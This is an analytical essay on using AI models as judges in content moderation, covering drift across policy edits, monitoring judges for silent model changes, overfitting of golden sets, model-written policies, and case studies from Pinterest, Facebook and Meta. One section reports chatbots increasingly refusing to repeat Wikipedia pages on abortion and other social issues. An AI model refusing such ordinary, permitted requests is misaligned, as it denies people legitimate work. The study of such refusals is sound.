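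Edits can also add up faster than the formula predicts. If a team only edits in response to complaints about posts that stayed up, each edit may flip a new 1% of verdicts from safe to violating and never flip any back. Fifty such edits would change 50% of verdicts. Adding up the logged changes from each edit gives an upper limit on the total, because a verdict has to flip at least once to differ from the original. Finding the actual figure requires comparing the current verdicts directly with the original ones.

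Drift is harder to see on most services because few posts break the rules. Suppose the forum removes 5% of posts, and each edit flips 1% of all verdicts, half in each direction, so the number of removals stays level. Each edit then keeps a tenth of the posts that the previous version would have removed, and removes an equal number that it would have kept. If the flips are random, after ten edits only about 36% of the posts that the original version would have removed would still come down, yet the original and latest versions would agree on 94% of all posts. A forum should therefore also measure flips as a share of the posts it removes.

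The 1% is an illustration, and a single edit can have a much larger effect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) uses the term "prompt drift" for repeated refinements that have unintended effects on unrelated behaviour. Commey tested two small open models on sets of 30 cases. Stronger instructions about output format improved both models at extracting structured data. But on a test of answering from cited documents, Qwen 2.5 7B went from passing 26 of the 30 cases to passing 9 after Commey appended generic rules to the prompt. The task wasn't moderation and the sets were small, but a policy team that tests only the behaviour it meant to improve would miss a failure like this.

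### Comparing each version with a fixed baseline

To limit drift, the forum keeps one approved version as a baseline and compares every new draft with both it and the previous version. It might allow 2% of verdicts to differ from the previous version and 5% from the baseline. If each edit flips a random 1% of verdicts, the sixth edit exceeds the 5% limit. Someone with authority over the rule then reviews all the verdicts that have changed since the baseline and either approves the changes or has the text changed back.

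The baseline has to include stored posts and the verdicts they received, because the provider may retire the old judge before anyone wants to run it again. Stored verdicts also let the forum separate the effect of its edits from the effect of a new judge. Suppose the forum has 1,000 stored posts. It reruns them with the baseline text and the current judge, and 60 verdicts differ from the stored ones. The text is the same, so those changes come from the judge. It then runs the posts with the current text and the same judge, and 30 verdicts differ from the first rerun because of the edits. Both counts include some rerun noise, which the forum should subtract, as in the calculation of excess flips.

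### Detecting a changed judge

A forum that compares versions only when it edits the text will miss any change made between edits to the AI model that enforces it. Such changes can be large. Mitra and Mahmud's *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) cites 2024 work by Ma and colleagues on detecting toxic language, in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across updates to commercial online models.

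*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to monitor for this continuously. Many companies have an AI judge score their product's answers, and when the scores fall, they can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge changed. Li's method adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge scores an anchor at regular intervals among the new items. Because the anchors and their labels stay the same, if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

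It is hard to tell when the gap has moved enough to show that the judge has changed. A common practice is to rerun a significance test on recent results whenever a new one arrives. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, which adds up over thousands of tests. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's runs on data where nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running bet against the assumption that the judge is unchanged. An imaginary stake of 1 grows when the gap moves away from its starting value in the direction of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. In the main experiment, Li ran ten such bets at once, one in each direction for each of five scoring scales, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%, no matter how often the team checked.

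Li then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, without signaling the change to the monitor. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one check for every twenty new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A forum that keeps a few dozen old posts as anchors would probably miss a moderate change.

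Anchors, like golden sets, need checking item by item. The two Gemini judges' average scores for correctness differed by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judges gave the same score to 70% of answers. Li's experiments concern the quality of AI answers and summaries, so the figures may not apply to moderation.

### New words and new events

Testing the judge on a fixed golden set can't detect changes in what members write. If sellers on the forum start calling an aiming program "vitamins", the judge may pass every advertisement, but its score won't change because the golden set doesn't contain the new word. To catch this, experts have to label recent posts, including ones the judge passed.

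Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges on 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2025, later than most of the judges' training data. They wrote each prompt so that nobody could tell whether it was safe without knowing the new term. The judges' average F1 was 0.57. Adding a short explanation of the term raised it by 0.06. Explanations from other prompts made no significant difference, so the judges were using the content of the explanation.

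Adding a glossary to the prompt is thus an easy partial remedy, and far quicker than training a new model. But many errors remain, and someone has to notice each new word before it can be added. A glossary may also help little when the judge already knows the language. Explaining regional terms brought no consistent benefit on the researchers' prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Each new entry also changes the policy, so it could flip unrelated verdicts.

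### Reviewers whose criteria shift

All these comparisons use experts' labels as the standard, but experts' criteria change too. The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), a study that observed nine practitioners building automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and things from tweets, and the participants graded its answers with a thumbs up or down.

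Participants' criteria changed in two ways as they graded. Some added a criterion when they saw a new type of bad answer, and others reinterpreted an existing one. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. One of these two also twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

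Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They doubt that more time would solve it, because the criteria depended on which outputs people happened to see, and new outputs keep arriving. Their evidence comes from nine developers who worked for up to 40 minutes on a low-stakes task. Policy experts with long experience of a rule may change their criteria less. But the forum's experts were in the same position as the developers when they first saw a game account for sale with a cheat already installed.

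Later tools are built on the assumption that people work this way. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring system that helps users derive criteria from outputs instead of asking for them at the start. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), people acted as policy designers for a platform such as a campus forum, and had to allow criticism while filtering out personal attacks and slurs. The system generated test comments and explored variations around each failure, so the test set grew along with the prompt.

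Growing a test set this way helps people find out what they want, but it leaves no fixed standard to check revisions against. If the experts revise the text and the labels together, the judge can keep agreeing with them on 95% of posts while both the judge and the experts move away from what the forum approved. The new criteria may also be no better than the old ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and some came to associate credibility with the number of sources an answer cited, whether or not the sources were authentic.

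The tool that applies a rule can also influence how the rule is written. Chakrabarti and colleagues revised their draft policies partly so that their automated labelling tool could interpret them more accurately. Such revisions often make a rule clearer for everyone. But if the tool can't tell a warning about a dishonest cheat seller from an advertisement, the easiest way to raise agreement is to drop the distinction from the rule.

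A forum can measure the shift by mixing old posts into the new ones its experts label, hiding the old labels, and counting how many labels change. Some labels will change through carelessness, so it helps to have several experts label the same posts. Using another AI judge would be cheaper, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation, because judges that check one another can amplify a shared preference, such as one for fluent answers over accurate ones.

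### When to replace the baseline

A baseline eventually becomes misleading. If the forum deliberately allows cheats for offline play, every such post will count as drift from the old version from then on. The new version should become the baseline once the people entitled to approve the rule have seen and accepted the accumulated flips. After a narrow decision like this one, relabeling only the affected posts may be enough, so that unintended flips elsewhere remain visible.

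The forum should also add recent posts when the stored ones no longer resemble what members write. Li notes that anchors need periodic refreshing if the human standard changes, because a judge that disagrees with outdated labels has not necessarily changed.

Neither reason justifies replacing the baseline automatically with each release. If the baseline changes with every edit, each draft is compared only with the previous version, and the 32% problem returns. The forum also shouldn't replace the baseline merely because drafts keep exceeding the limit, since that is when someone most needs to review the changes. It can compare drafts with both the old and new baselines for a few releases, and keep the first baseline permanently. Comparing the current rule with that first version once a year shows how much the rule has changed in total, including through edits that people approved one at a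 time without considering their combined effect.

### How a golden set wears out

Frequent edits also make the golden set a less reliable test of the judge. When experts clarify the wording after reading the judge's mistakes, as in OpenAI's 2023 routine, they fit the text more closely to those particular examples, so the judge's score on them no longer fairly estimates how it will do on new posts.

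Even a team that never reads the examples can pick a draft that scored well by luck. Suppose the golden set has 200 posts and the team tries 100 drafts, each with a true accuracy of 90%. The standard deviation of a draft's score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the drafts make independent errors, the best of the 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 95%. On new posts, the winning draft will be right 90% of the time, like the others.

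Drafts of the same policy share many of their errors, so luck adds less to the winner's score. With a correlation of 0.8 between the drafts' scores, the winner would gain a little over two points by chance instead of five. A larger golden set also reduces this gain. With 2,000 posts and independent errors, it would be under two points, but experts would have to label ten times as many posts.

Mitra and Mahmud saw the effect when they had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks, for up to three rounds each. They selected the prompt that scored best on a validation set, then tested it on new questions not used in the revisions. In the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on new ones. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, three got worse on new questions. On a test about which statements count as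 hearsay under US law, GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on validation but lost 2 on new questions. The loss was a net one question out of 49, but 17 answers had switched between right and wrong. In a separate check, they let GPT-5 see the test questions while it revised. Accuracy on those questions was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the questions were hidden.

Very small sets of examples can fail to distinguish drafts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by 8.34 points on 120 new ones. But overfitting doesn't always erase the improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also selected prompts on 24 tasks, and the chosen prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks about different topics. The gain was smaller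 than in validation, which the paper attributes to selecting on a small sample with a noisy judge.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues developed the reusable holdout, a method for testing against the same hidden data many times. To use it, the forum would split its labelled posts into a working set that the writers can read and a holdout that they can't. For each draft, a program compares the accuracy on the two sets. If the figures are close, it reports only the accuracy on the working set, so the writers learn almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, the draft has probably overfitted, and the program reports the holdout accuracy with some random noise added. The program also adds noise to the comparison, so that writers can't work out individual labels by trying many slightly different drafts.

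With this procedure, the answers stay close to the true accuracy even when each draft depends on earlier answers. The number of questions it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as only a limited number of them expose overfitting. Once that limit is reached, the forum needs a new holdout. The guarantee assumes that new posts resemble the old ones, so it offers no protection against new slang. The procedure also needs a lot of data. A holdout of 200 posts can't reliably detect a difference of one or two points even for a single draft, and the added noise makes it less precise.

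A small service can get most of the benefit from simpler testing rules. Writers can test as often as they like on the working set. Somebody outside the policy team holds the hidden posts, runs one check per release and tells the writers only whether the draft passed. The team also records how many drafts it tried, because the best score among 100 drafts is more likely to be luck than the best among three. Every few months, experts label a fresh sample to replace the hidden posts, which move to the working set. A team that edits more often will therefore need to spend more on labels to trust its scores.

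### When a model rewrites the policy

Drafts can accumulate much faster when a model writes them. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) automates the whole revision cycle for a different kind of written rules, the guidelines for marking diseases, chemicals and other terms in biomedical texts. A model labels ten documents under the current guideline, and a program groups its errors and picks the most frequent type. The model then explains the pattern, turns it into a general rule with an exception, and adds the rule to the guideline. The model is instructed not to change labels that are already correct. The cycle repeats until the score stops improving.

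In one run, GPT-5 missed seven mentions of disease classes, and the first new rule cut this to one. Some rules also fixed errors they hadn't targeted, but others introduced false positives. On 100 separate documents, the rewritten guidelines raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.03, and the gains weren't statistically significant for every model. Supplying the original human guideline had brought much larger gains, up to 0.27. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ten documents may be too few. A round of rewriting cost as little as five cents with DeepSeek and about two dollars with GPT-5, so cost would not stop anyone from doing this daily.

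A model can also write the first draft. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that starts from a short definition of a subject, searches the web, extracts rules and organises them into a moderation policy. On OpenAI's public moderation examples, two small judge models achieved a higher F1 with these policies than with the definition alone or a few labelled examples. In several areas, the policies were competitive with expert-written sections.

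These systems choose wording by how well the resulting verdicts match a set of labels. The labels therefore determine what the policy prohibits, and an error or bias in them becomes a rule. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a new exception is fair or whether members would understand it. A person can read the rewritten policy and object, but that safeguard weakens if the model produces a new version every day.

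Some designs include automatic checks on revisions. *VEPA* (2026) has a model propose changes to the rules that restrict an AI agent, such as deleting a rule, splitting a broad one or merging duplicates. The rules are in a formal language, so a program can reject any version in which an "allow" rule and a "block" rule overlap. This catches contradictions that a human editor might miss in a long document, but a rule can pass the check and still not be what its owner wanted. The check also can't be run on policies written in ordinary English.

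Another option is to limit needless changes to answers. On the hearsay questions, Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 which answers its previous edit had fixed and which it had broken. On the examples used for revision, this cut the number of changed answers by about 40%, with similar net gains. It didn't improve accuracy on new questions, and the researchers call the experiment exploratory. Still, fewer changes at the same accuracy are better for a forum, because fewer members see their posts treated differently for no benefit.

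### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest runs a system that combines several of these precautions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of each day's views that goes to content that breaks a given policy. A program samples content from the day's views, favouring items that many people saw or that other models rate as risky, and then weights the results to correct for this. A language model reads the policy and labels each item. Pinterest uses these labels only to measure the problem, not to decide which posts to remove.

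Before a measurement goes live, the model and prompt must reach a minimum quality on a golden set labelled by policy experts. Afterwards, people check a random part of the daily sample, and the company periodically tests the model on refreshed golden sets. Dobi and colleagues say these tests should catch policy drift, content shift and model updates. If prevalence shifts by more than a set amount within a week, the system alerts an employee. Experts must also review changes to the prompt or policy. According to Dobi and colleagues, this review adds work but prevents "silent metric shifts".

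Such checks matter because a small change in the labelling model can look like a change in users' behaviour. If r is the share of violations that the model catches and f is the share of innocent content that it wrongly flags, then

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose 1% of views go to violating content, and the model correctly flags 90% of those views (r) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (f). It will report a violation rate of 1.89%, nearly twice the true figure. If an update raises f to 1.5%, the reported rate will rise by about a quarter, to about 2.39%, even though nothing on the site has changed. Pinterest doesn't normally correct its headline figure for these errors, but it monitors both error rates.

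Edits to the policy can have the same effect, because Pinterest counts violations under the policy in force each day. If a team loosens a rule in June, prevalence can fall in June without users seeing anything different. To compare May with June, the company would have to relabel May's sample under the new text. It can do this because it stores the sampled items and the versions of the policy, prompt and model.

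Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' in relative terms, and its F1 within about 0.5%, at less than a tenth of the cost. The system had run daily for over a year. They keep the prevalence confidential and don't say how often their checks caught drift. Pinterest's system is therefore good evidence that a large platform can afford continuous checks, but weaker evidence of how well the checks work.

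### AI Watchman's checks from outside

People outside a company can't compare its old and new instructions, but they can look for changes by sending its models the same content repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that does this. Every two weeks, it asks OpenAI and DeepSeek chatbots to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues and records which pages they refuse. It also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week. The researchers froze the text of each page, so edits on Wikipedia can't explain a change in the results.

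In summer 2025, most refusal rates were low, averaging 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon after. OpenAI had not announced any policy change on abortion.

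The percentages are less dramatic as counts, since GPT-5's rise came from two pages. To rule out chance, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times but hadn't refused it in the regular checks, so one request every two weeks can miss a page that a model refuses most of the time.

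The researchers conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased, but they can't say why. The cause could be a deliberate policy change, some other update, or random variation. All the repeated requests came after the rise, so they don't show how consistently the model had accepted these pages before. GPT-4.1's stated reasons don't help much either, because about 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text even though it repeated many longer pages.

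AI Watchman measures chatbots' refusals, which can come from training as well as from written instructions, so it can't attribute a change to an edited policy. But it shows that outsiders can notice unannounced changes. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly checks would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in model fees. Repeating each request often enough to measure random variation could multiply that a hundredfold, to more than $1 million.

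## What is lost when rule-making no longer has to be slow

A forum that compares verdicts across versions of a rule can find out whether an edit did what its author intended, but not whether the edit was a good idea. Platforms used to have time to discuss that while they retrained reviewers and classifiers, but a platform that can change a rule in an afternoon may skip the discussion.

This worry rests on three premises:

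1. While enforcement was slow to change, platforms had to discuss a rule before changing it.
2. The discussion caught mistakes and gave the people affected a say.
3. Now that an edit takes effect at once, nobody has to hold the discussion.

The conclusion is that rules will get worse or lose legitimacy, meaning people will have less reason to accept a rule when it goes against them. Either loss can happen without the other. For example, an engineer working alone overnight might write an excellent rule about selling cheats, but members who had no part in it could still resent having to follow it. We can call this the argument from friction, because its premise is that the effort of changing rules makes them good.

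### Facebook's policy forum

Facebook published an unusually detailed record, for a large platform, of how it discussed its rules. Every two weeks, policy staff from 11 offices met with lawyers, counterterrorism specialists, product managers and the people who ran content review, according to Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018). A proposal normally came before them twice. A specialist first introduced the problem in a "heads up". Working groups then studied examples and consulted outsiders, and the specialist returned with several options and a recommendation.

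Facebook's *Content Standards Forum* (2018), the first minutes the company published, covers a proposal to extend the spam rules from commercial spam to all fake engagement. Staff had held several internal meetings and consulted six outside experts, who disagreed. Some wanted the rule to cover only commercial spam, because inauthentic behaviour is hard to define. Others thought past reluctance to count political messages as spam had allowed them to spread. The presenters compared the proposal with keeping the old rule and listed drawbacks of both, including the risk that "spam" would become a catch-all.

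Someone at the meeting then asked about a recent failure in India, where a spam classifier had disabled the accounts of journalists. Several of them had repeatedly shared their own articles from sites that Facebook rated as low quality. The presenters admitted that the company's standard classifiers had not accounted for how people in India use the internet, and said that the new rule would need manual review by people who understood local habits. Facebook already knew about the mistake, but the question made the people proposing the new rule answer for it in front of colleagues who could object.

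The proposal passed by default, since the chair said it would stand "unless there are objections". Smaller groups were to draft the precise policy language afterwards. The forum had therefore debated the rule's purpose and risks, but not the wording that reviewers would apply. An AI judge's verdicts also depend on the wording, so a meeting that approves only the purpose leaves part of the rule undecided.

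The outsiders also had limited say. The *Guide for Conducting Inclusive Stakeholder Engagement* (2024), from Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes consultation as "a means of building legitimacy for our policies". When outside views conflict, Meta looks for the most persuasive ones and isn't necessarily trying to reconcile them all. The people it consults can inform a decision and learn the result, but they can't vote on it.

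### What reviewers noticed

Logistics used to take up most of the time needed to change a rule. Retraining moderators alone can take months, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, which reports on a 2024 talk by Dave Willner. Willner drafted much of Facebook's early rulebook and later helped write *CoPE*. If the logistics take ten weeks and the discussion takes two, an AI judge can save the ten weeks without shortening the discussion.

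But some of the logistics also helped policy teams find out what was wrong with a rule. People who have to learn a rule ask what it means. Palla and colleagues describe annotators testing draft policies by inventing hypothetical posts and exploring edge cases. Facebook often gave the same post to several reviewers and passed their disagreements to a supervisor. According to Jud Hoffman, a former policy manager there, reviewers in India once received a list of visible signs of sexual content, followed by an instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual to them. Within a day or two, wrong decisions jumped because reviewers were removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing, and these mistakes revealed that the instruction was badly written.

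| Part of the old process | What it told the policy team | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling thousands of posts | Where labellers read the rule differently | Shrinks to a golden set |
| Training reviewers | Which clauses people found confusing | Disappears |
| Meetings between departments | Objections and past failures | Continue if someone schedules them |
| Outside consultation | Local knowledge and likely harms | Continues if someone arranges it |
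| Reviewers' reports of unclear cases | Gaps that appeared after launch | Disappear unless people sample verdicts |

A forum can recover some of this with little effort by comparing verdicts under two paraphrases of a rule, as Zentropi did to find vague wording. Paraphrases won't help when a rule is clear but has a consequence that its authors would reject. A human reviewer who has to delete a member's harmless joke under such a rule may complain about it, whereas an AI judge will apply the rule without objecting.

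### Slow enforcement without discussion

Facebook's history suggests that slow enforcement did not force platforms to discuss their rules. The legal scholar Klonick (2020) recounts that Facebook changed its detailed rules without public knowledge for fourteen years. In its early years, a few dozen people worked from a one-page list of things to delete. Willner, supervised by Hoffman, later wrote an internal rulebook of about 15,000 words. Changes were slow because Facebook needed a worldwide workforce to apply the rulebook, but a small group in Silicon Valley still decided the rules. Klonick finds little evidence of input from the Global South, where most of Facebook's users lived. Facebook did not publish its internal rules until April 2018, and it published its first forum minutes seven months later.

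Klonick argues that outside pressure, above all bad press, did more to change the rules. In September 2016, the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it and suspended his account. The newspaper *Aftenposten* printed an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on its front page, and within hours of the outcry Facebook's chief operating officer promised to examine the policies responsible. Facebook then created new rules for images it would normally remove but that matter in context. Almost three years later, the details were still unsettled. In its *Product Policy Forum* slides (2019), Facebook acknowledged that its public policy gave little detail about how it decided what was newsworthy, and proposed criteria for politicians' speech.

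An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes Klonick's comparison of this process to "a common law system", in which rules develop through new cases and outside criticism. That suggests a better version of the argument from friction, which is that rules improved when the people writing them had to confront particular cases and people who objected to the outcomes. Slow enforcement was neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The analogy is limited, though, because common-law judges publish their reasons and don't work for one of the parties.

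Twitter showed in December 2022 how fast a platform could act without a language model as judge. On December 18, about seven weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, it banned users from promoting certain rival platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and Mastodon, and services such as Linktree that list a person's other accounts. Twitter suspended the investor Paul Graham after he told his followers that they could find his new Mastodon profile through his website. That evening, Musk apologised and promised votes on major policy changes, and Twitter soon deleted the announcement and the rule. The company also ran a poll on whether to have such a policy, and about 87% of votes were against it.

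Twitter relied on human reviewers, filters and trained classifiers at the time, so easy edits to an AI judge's instructions can't explain the haste. It was possible partly because a simple filter can recognise a link to Mastodon, and Twitter had begun blocking many such links days earlier. Platforms could always change rules about particular words and addresses quickly. With AI judges, they can change rules about meaning just as quickly, such as what counts as harassment or as an offer to sell cheats. Twitter also published its ban, so users could criticise it within hours, which they could not have done if the company had quietly edited a prompt.

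### Rules that suit the model

Even a platform that keeps discussing its rules may discuss them differently once a model has to apply them. Palla and colleagues call this danger technological determinism, in which a technology's capabilities shape social norms and institutions. Policy experts who write for a model may choose wording that it processes well over wording that fits the rule's purpose. If context-dependent rules perform badly, platforms may settle for simple ones, and different communities may end up with similar policies. Palla and colleagues compare this to the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, a set of American broadcasting guidelines that made local stations' programmes more alike.

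Their evidence supports only the first part of this account. Formatting affected accuracy in their playlist experiment, which gives writers a reason to adapt their style to the model, but the experiment doesn't show a platform changing what it prohibits for the same reason. Zentropi's team came closer to this when it revised draft policies partly to help its labelling tool interpret them, but those policies were for training a model and were not a community's own rules.

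Human enforcement also distorted rules, since Facebook fitted its policies to the people who applied them. Klonick describes how Willner and Hoffman replaced broad standards with precise rules about things "you could see in the content", because reviewers around the world wouldn't agree on what was offensive. An AI judge may relax the constraint of writing rules to suit reviewers, because it can process a long list of exceptions that a reviewer would struggle to remember.

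AI judges may push rules towards ideas that are already common in their training, because they handle unfamiliar concepts and interdependent rules badly. Suppose a game forum bans posts that spoil a puzzle for newcomers. Its moderators know which puzzles matter and how much of a hint is too much, while an AI judge may fall back on a general notion of spoilers. If the forum changes the rule to "no posts containing the word 'solution'", the judge will apply it more accurately, but the rule will be worse. The forum could instead keep the original rule and send possible spoilers to a person. Platforms that rely on the same few judges would also share their blind spots, so Palla and colleagues' worry about uniform rules has some merit, though nobody has yet measured the effect.

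### When volunteers stop applying their own rules

On many forums, the people who write the rules also enforce them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that such communities lose expertise when they hand enforcement to a model. A volunteer who decides whether a post breaks the rules draws on knowledge of the community and adds to it. A moderator who reads fifty posts about cheats learns that most "offers" come from confused newcomers, or that two old friends insult each other as a joke. Moderators use that knowledge when they next discuss the rules. If a model handles the posts, the volunteers can still meet and vote, but they know less about what they are voting on.

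Neumann and colleagues also expect some moderators to keep their prompts secret, for fear that members will use them to evade enforcement. Ordinary members would then be unable to see the version of the rules that the model applies, even though they had helped to write the rules. A community that rents a general-purpose model doesn't fully control how its rules are enforced, because the developer's instructions are supposed to take priority over the community's.

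Their position paper offers no data on whether any community has lost expertise this way. Using a judge could also build expertise, since volunteers who spend less time deleting spam have more time to discuss difficult cases. The effect depends largely on which posts the judge takes over. Moderators learn almost nothing from deleting another copy of the same advertisement but a good deal from arguing over a borderline joke, so a community could have the judge handle advertisements and leave borderline jokes to volunteers. Volunteers could also decide a random sample of posts before seeing the judge's verdicts, which would keep them in practice and provide fresh labels for the golden set.

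Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, partly because a model can't take responsibility for its output. The loss of expertise is a separate reason for a community to keep some enforcement for itself. It will still apply if model judges become more accurate, because even with a perfect judge, the volunteers would have less experience with their own rules.

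### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta is a much larger example of people handing over enforcement while keeping control of the rules. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its policies and rely less on the outside vendors that employ many of its reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company had begun testing tools built on large language models. By June, Meta had moved about half of its human review requests to such models and planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

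Officially, using AI for enforcement doesn't affect how Meta makes rules. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company promises that its experts will keep writing the policies, that its Community Standards won't change as part of the shift, and that AI will take over only where it has consistently beaten existing methods in tests. Meta also says people will keep making the highest-stakes decisions, such as final rulings on appeals over disabled accounts.

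Meta employees who spoke to the Guardian in November described having fewer people left to do this work. One spoke of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the Guardian passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Another tried to raise an issue with certain teams and found that they no longer existed, as Harrison Dupré recounts. A third called human reviewers "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions and policy decisions. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, adds that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included staff from its integrity teams, which deal with abuse such as incitement and coordinated disinformation.

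Meta's main answer is still that its newer systems average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. In March it reported that in early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These gains are substantial if they hold up in everyday use. But an average can hide worse results in particular languages, where employees say the systems struggle. Total mistakes can also rise even when the error rate falls. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision and AI makes 20% more decisions than people did, the total rises by about 4% (0.87 × 1.2 = 1.044).

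There is little outside evidence. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase could reflect more reporting by users or more violations, and the figures don't show which takedowns were wrong or which ones AI made.

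Meta tests its AI by comparing the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so the results measure how well the AI applies existing rules. They can't show whether policy writers still hear about rules that work badly, which is the concern in the argument from friction. The employee who found teams gone was describing the loss of that kind of contact, though a few anonymous accounts can't establish how common it is.

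According to The Decoder, Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions. If so, its system combines features of a judge and a trained classifier, so a major rule change may still require people to decide new cases. With fewer reviewers, Meta would have fewer of these decisions to train on.

### How procedure can freeze bad rules

The main reply to the argument from friction comes from administrative law, the law governing government agencies. A US agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments and explain its final decision. Congress set this procedure in 1946, and courts and presidents later demanded fuller explanations and more analysis. In 1992, the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that these additions had "ossified" rule-making. An agency that expects years of work followed by a lawsuit may keep an outdated rule, or make policy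 through informal guidance without public comment. In 1990, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had described how the US car safety agency, after defeats in court, largely turned from writing new safety standards to recalling defective cars.

Researchers who tested the ossification thesis found less ossification than many lawyers expected. In a 2000 study, William Jordan looked at rules that the federal appeals court in Washington had sent back to agencies for poor reasoning between 1985 and 1995. He found that the agencies usually achieved their aims anyway. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined far more rules in studies from 2010 and 2012. They found that agencies kept issuing many rules, mostly at a reasonable pace, and that evidence of serious or widespread ossification was weak.

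These studies measure how long agencies spent on the rules they worked on, but researchers can't count the rules that nobody dared to propose. Large collections of rules also mix minor adjustments with major reforms. Significant workplace safety standards took much longer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in 2012 that they had taken more than seven years on average since 1981. Procedure seems to slow some agencies badly and most only moderately.

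Facebook's 2018 minutes contain a case that looks like ossification. Staff knew the company was removing innocent photographs of partly dressed children. One person recalled a television segment from a few years earlier about Facebook treating mothers' pictures as pornographic. The forum planned a working group, and a presenter warned that the full process might end with the rule unchanged. Caution made sense because a looser rule could have helped people who exploit children, but parents kept losing harmless pictures while the company deliberated.

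Delay has drawbacks, but the ossification thesis is an argument against slow procedures, and discussion can be quick. The Facebook forum, for example, met every two weeks. A platform that no longer needs months to retrain reviewers can spend two weeks discussing a rule and still finish far sooner than before.

### Requiring discussion once technology no longer does

Rules can require a delay even when technology doesn't. A government agency could publish a binding regulation tomorrow, but it waits for public comments because the law requires it to and because courts can strike down a regulation if the agency skipped that step without a valid excuse.

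Exceptions can grow even when courts review their use. Agencies may skip advance comment when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. In another 2012 report, the Government Accountability Office found that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, often by invoking this exception. Platforms need a similar exception, since a forum facing a wave of scams can't wait two weeks to change its rules, but usually no court can stop them from overusing it.

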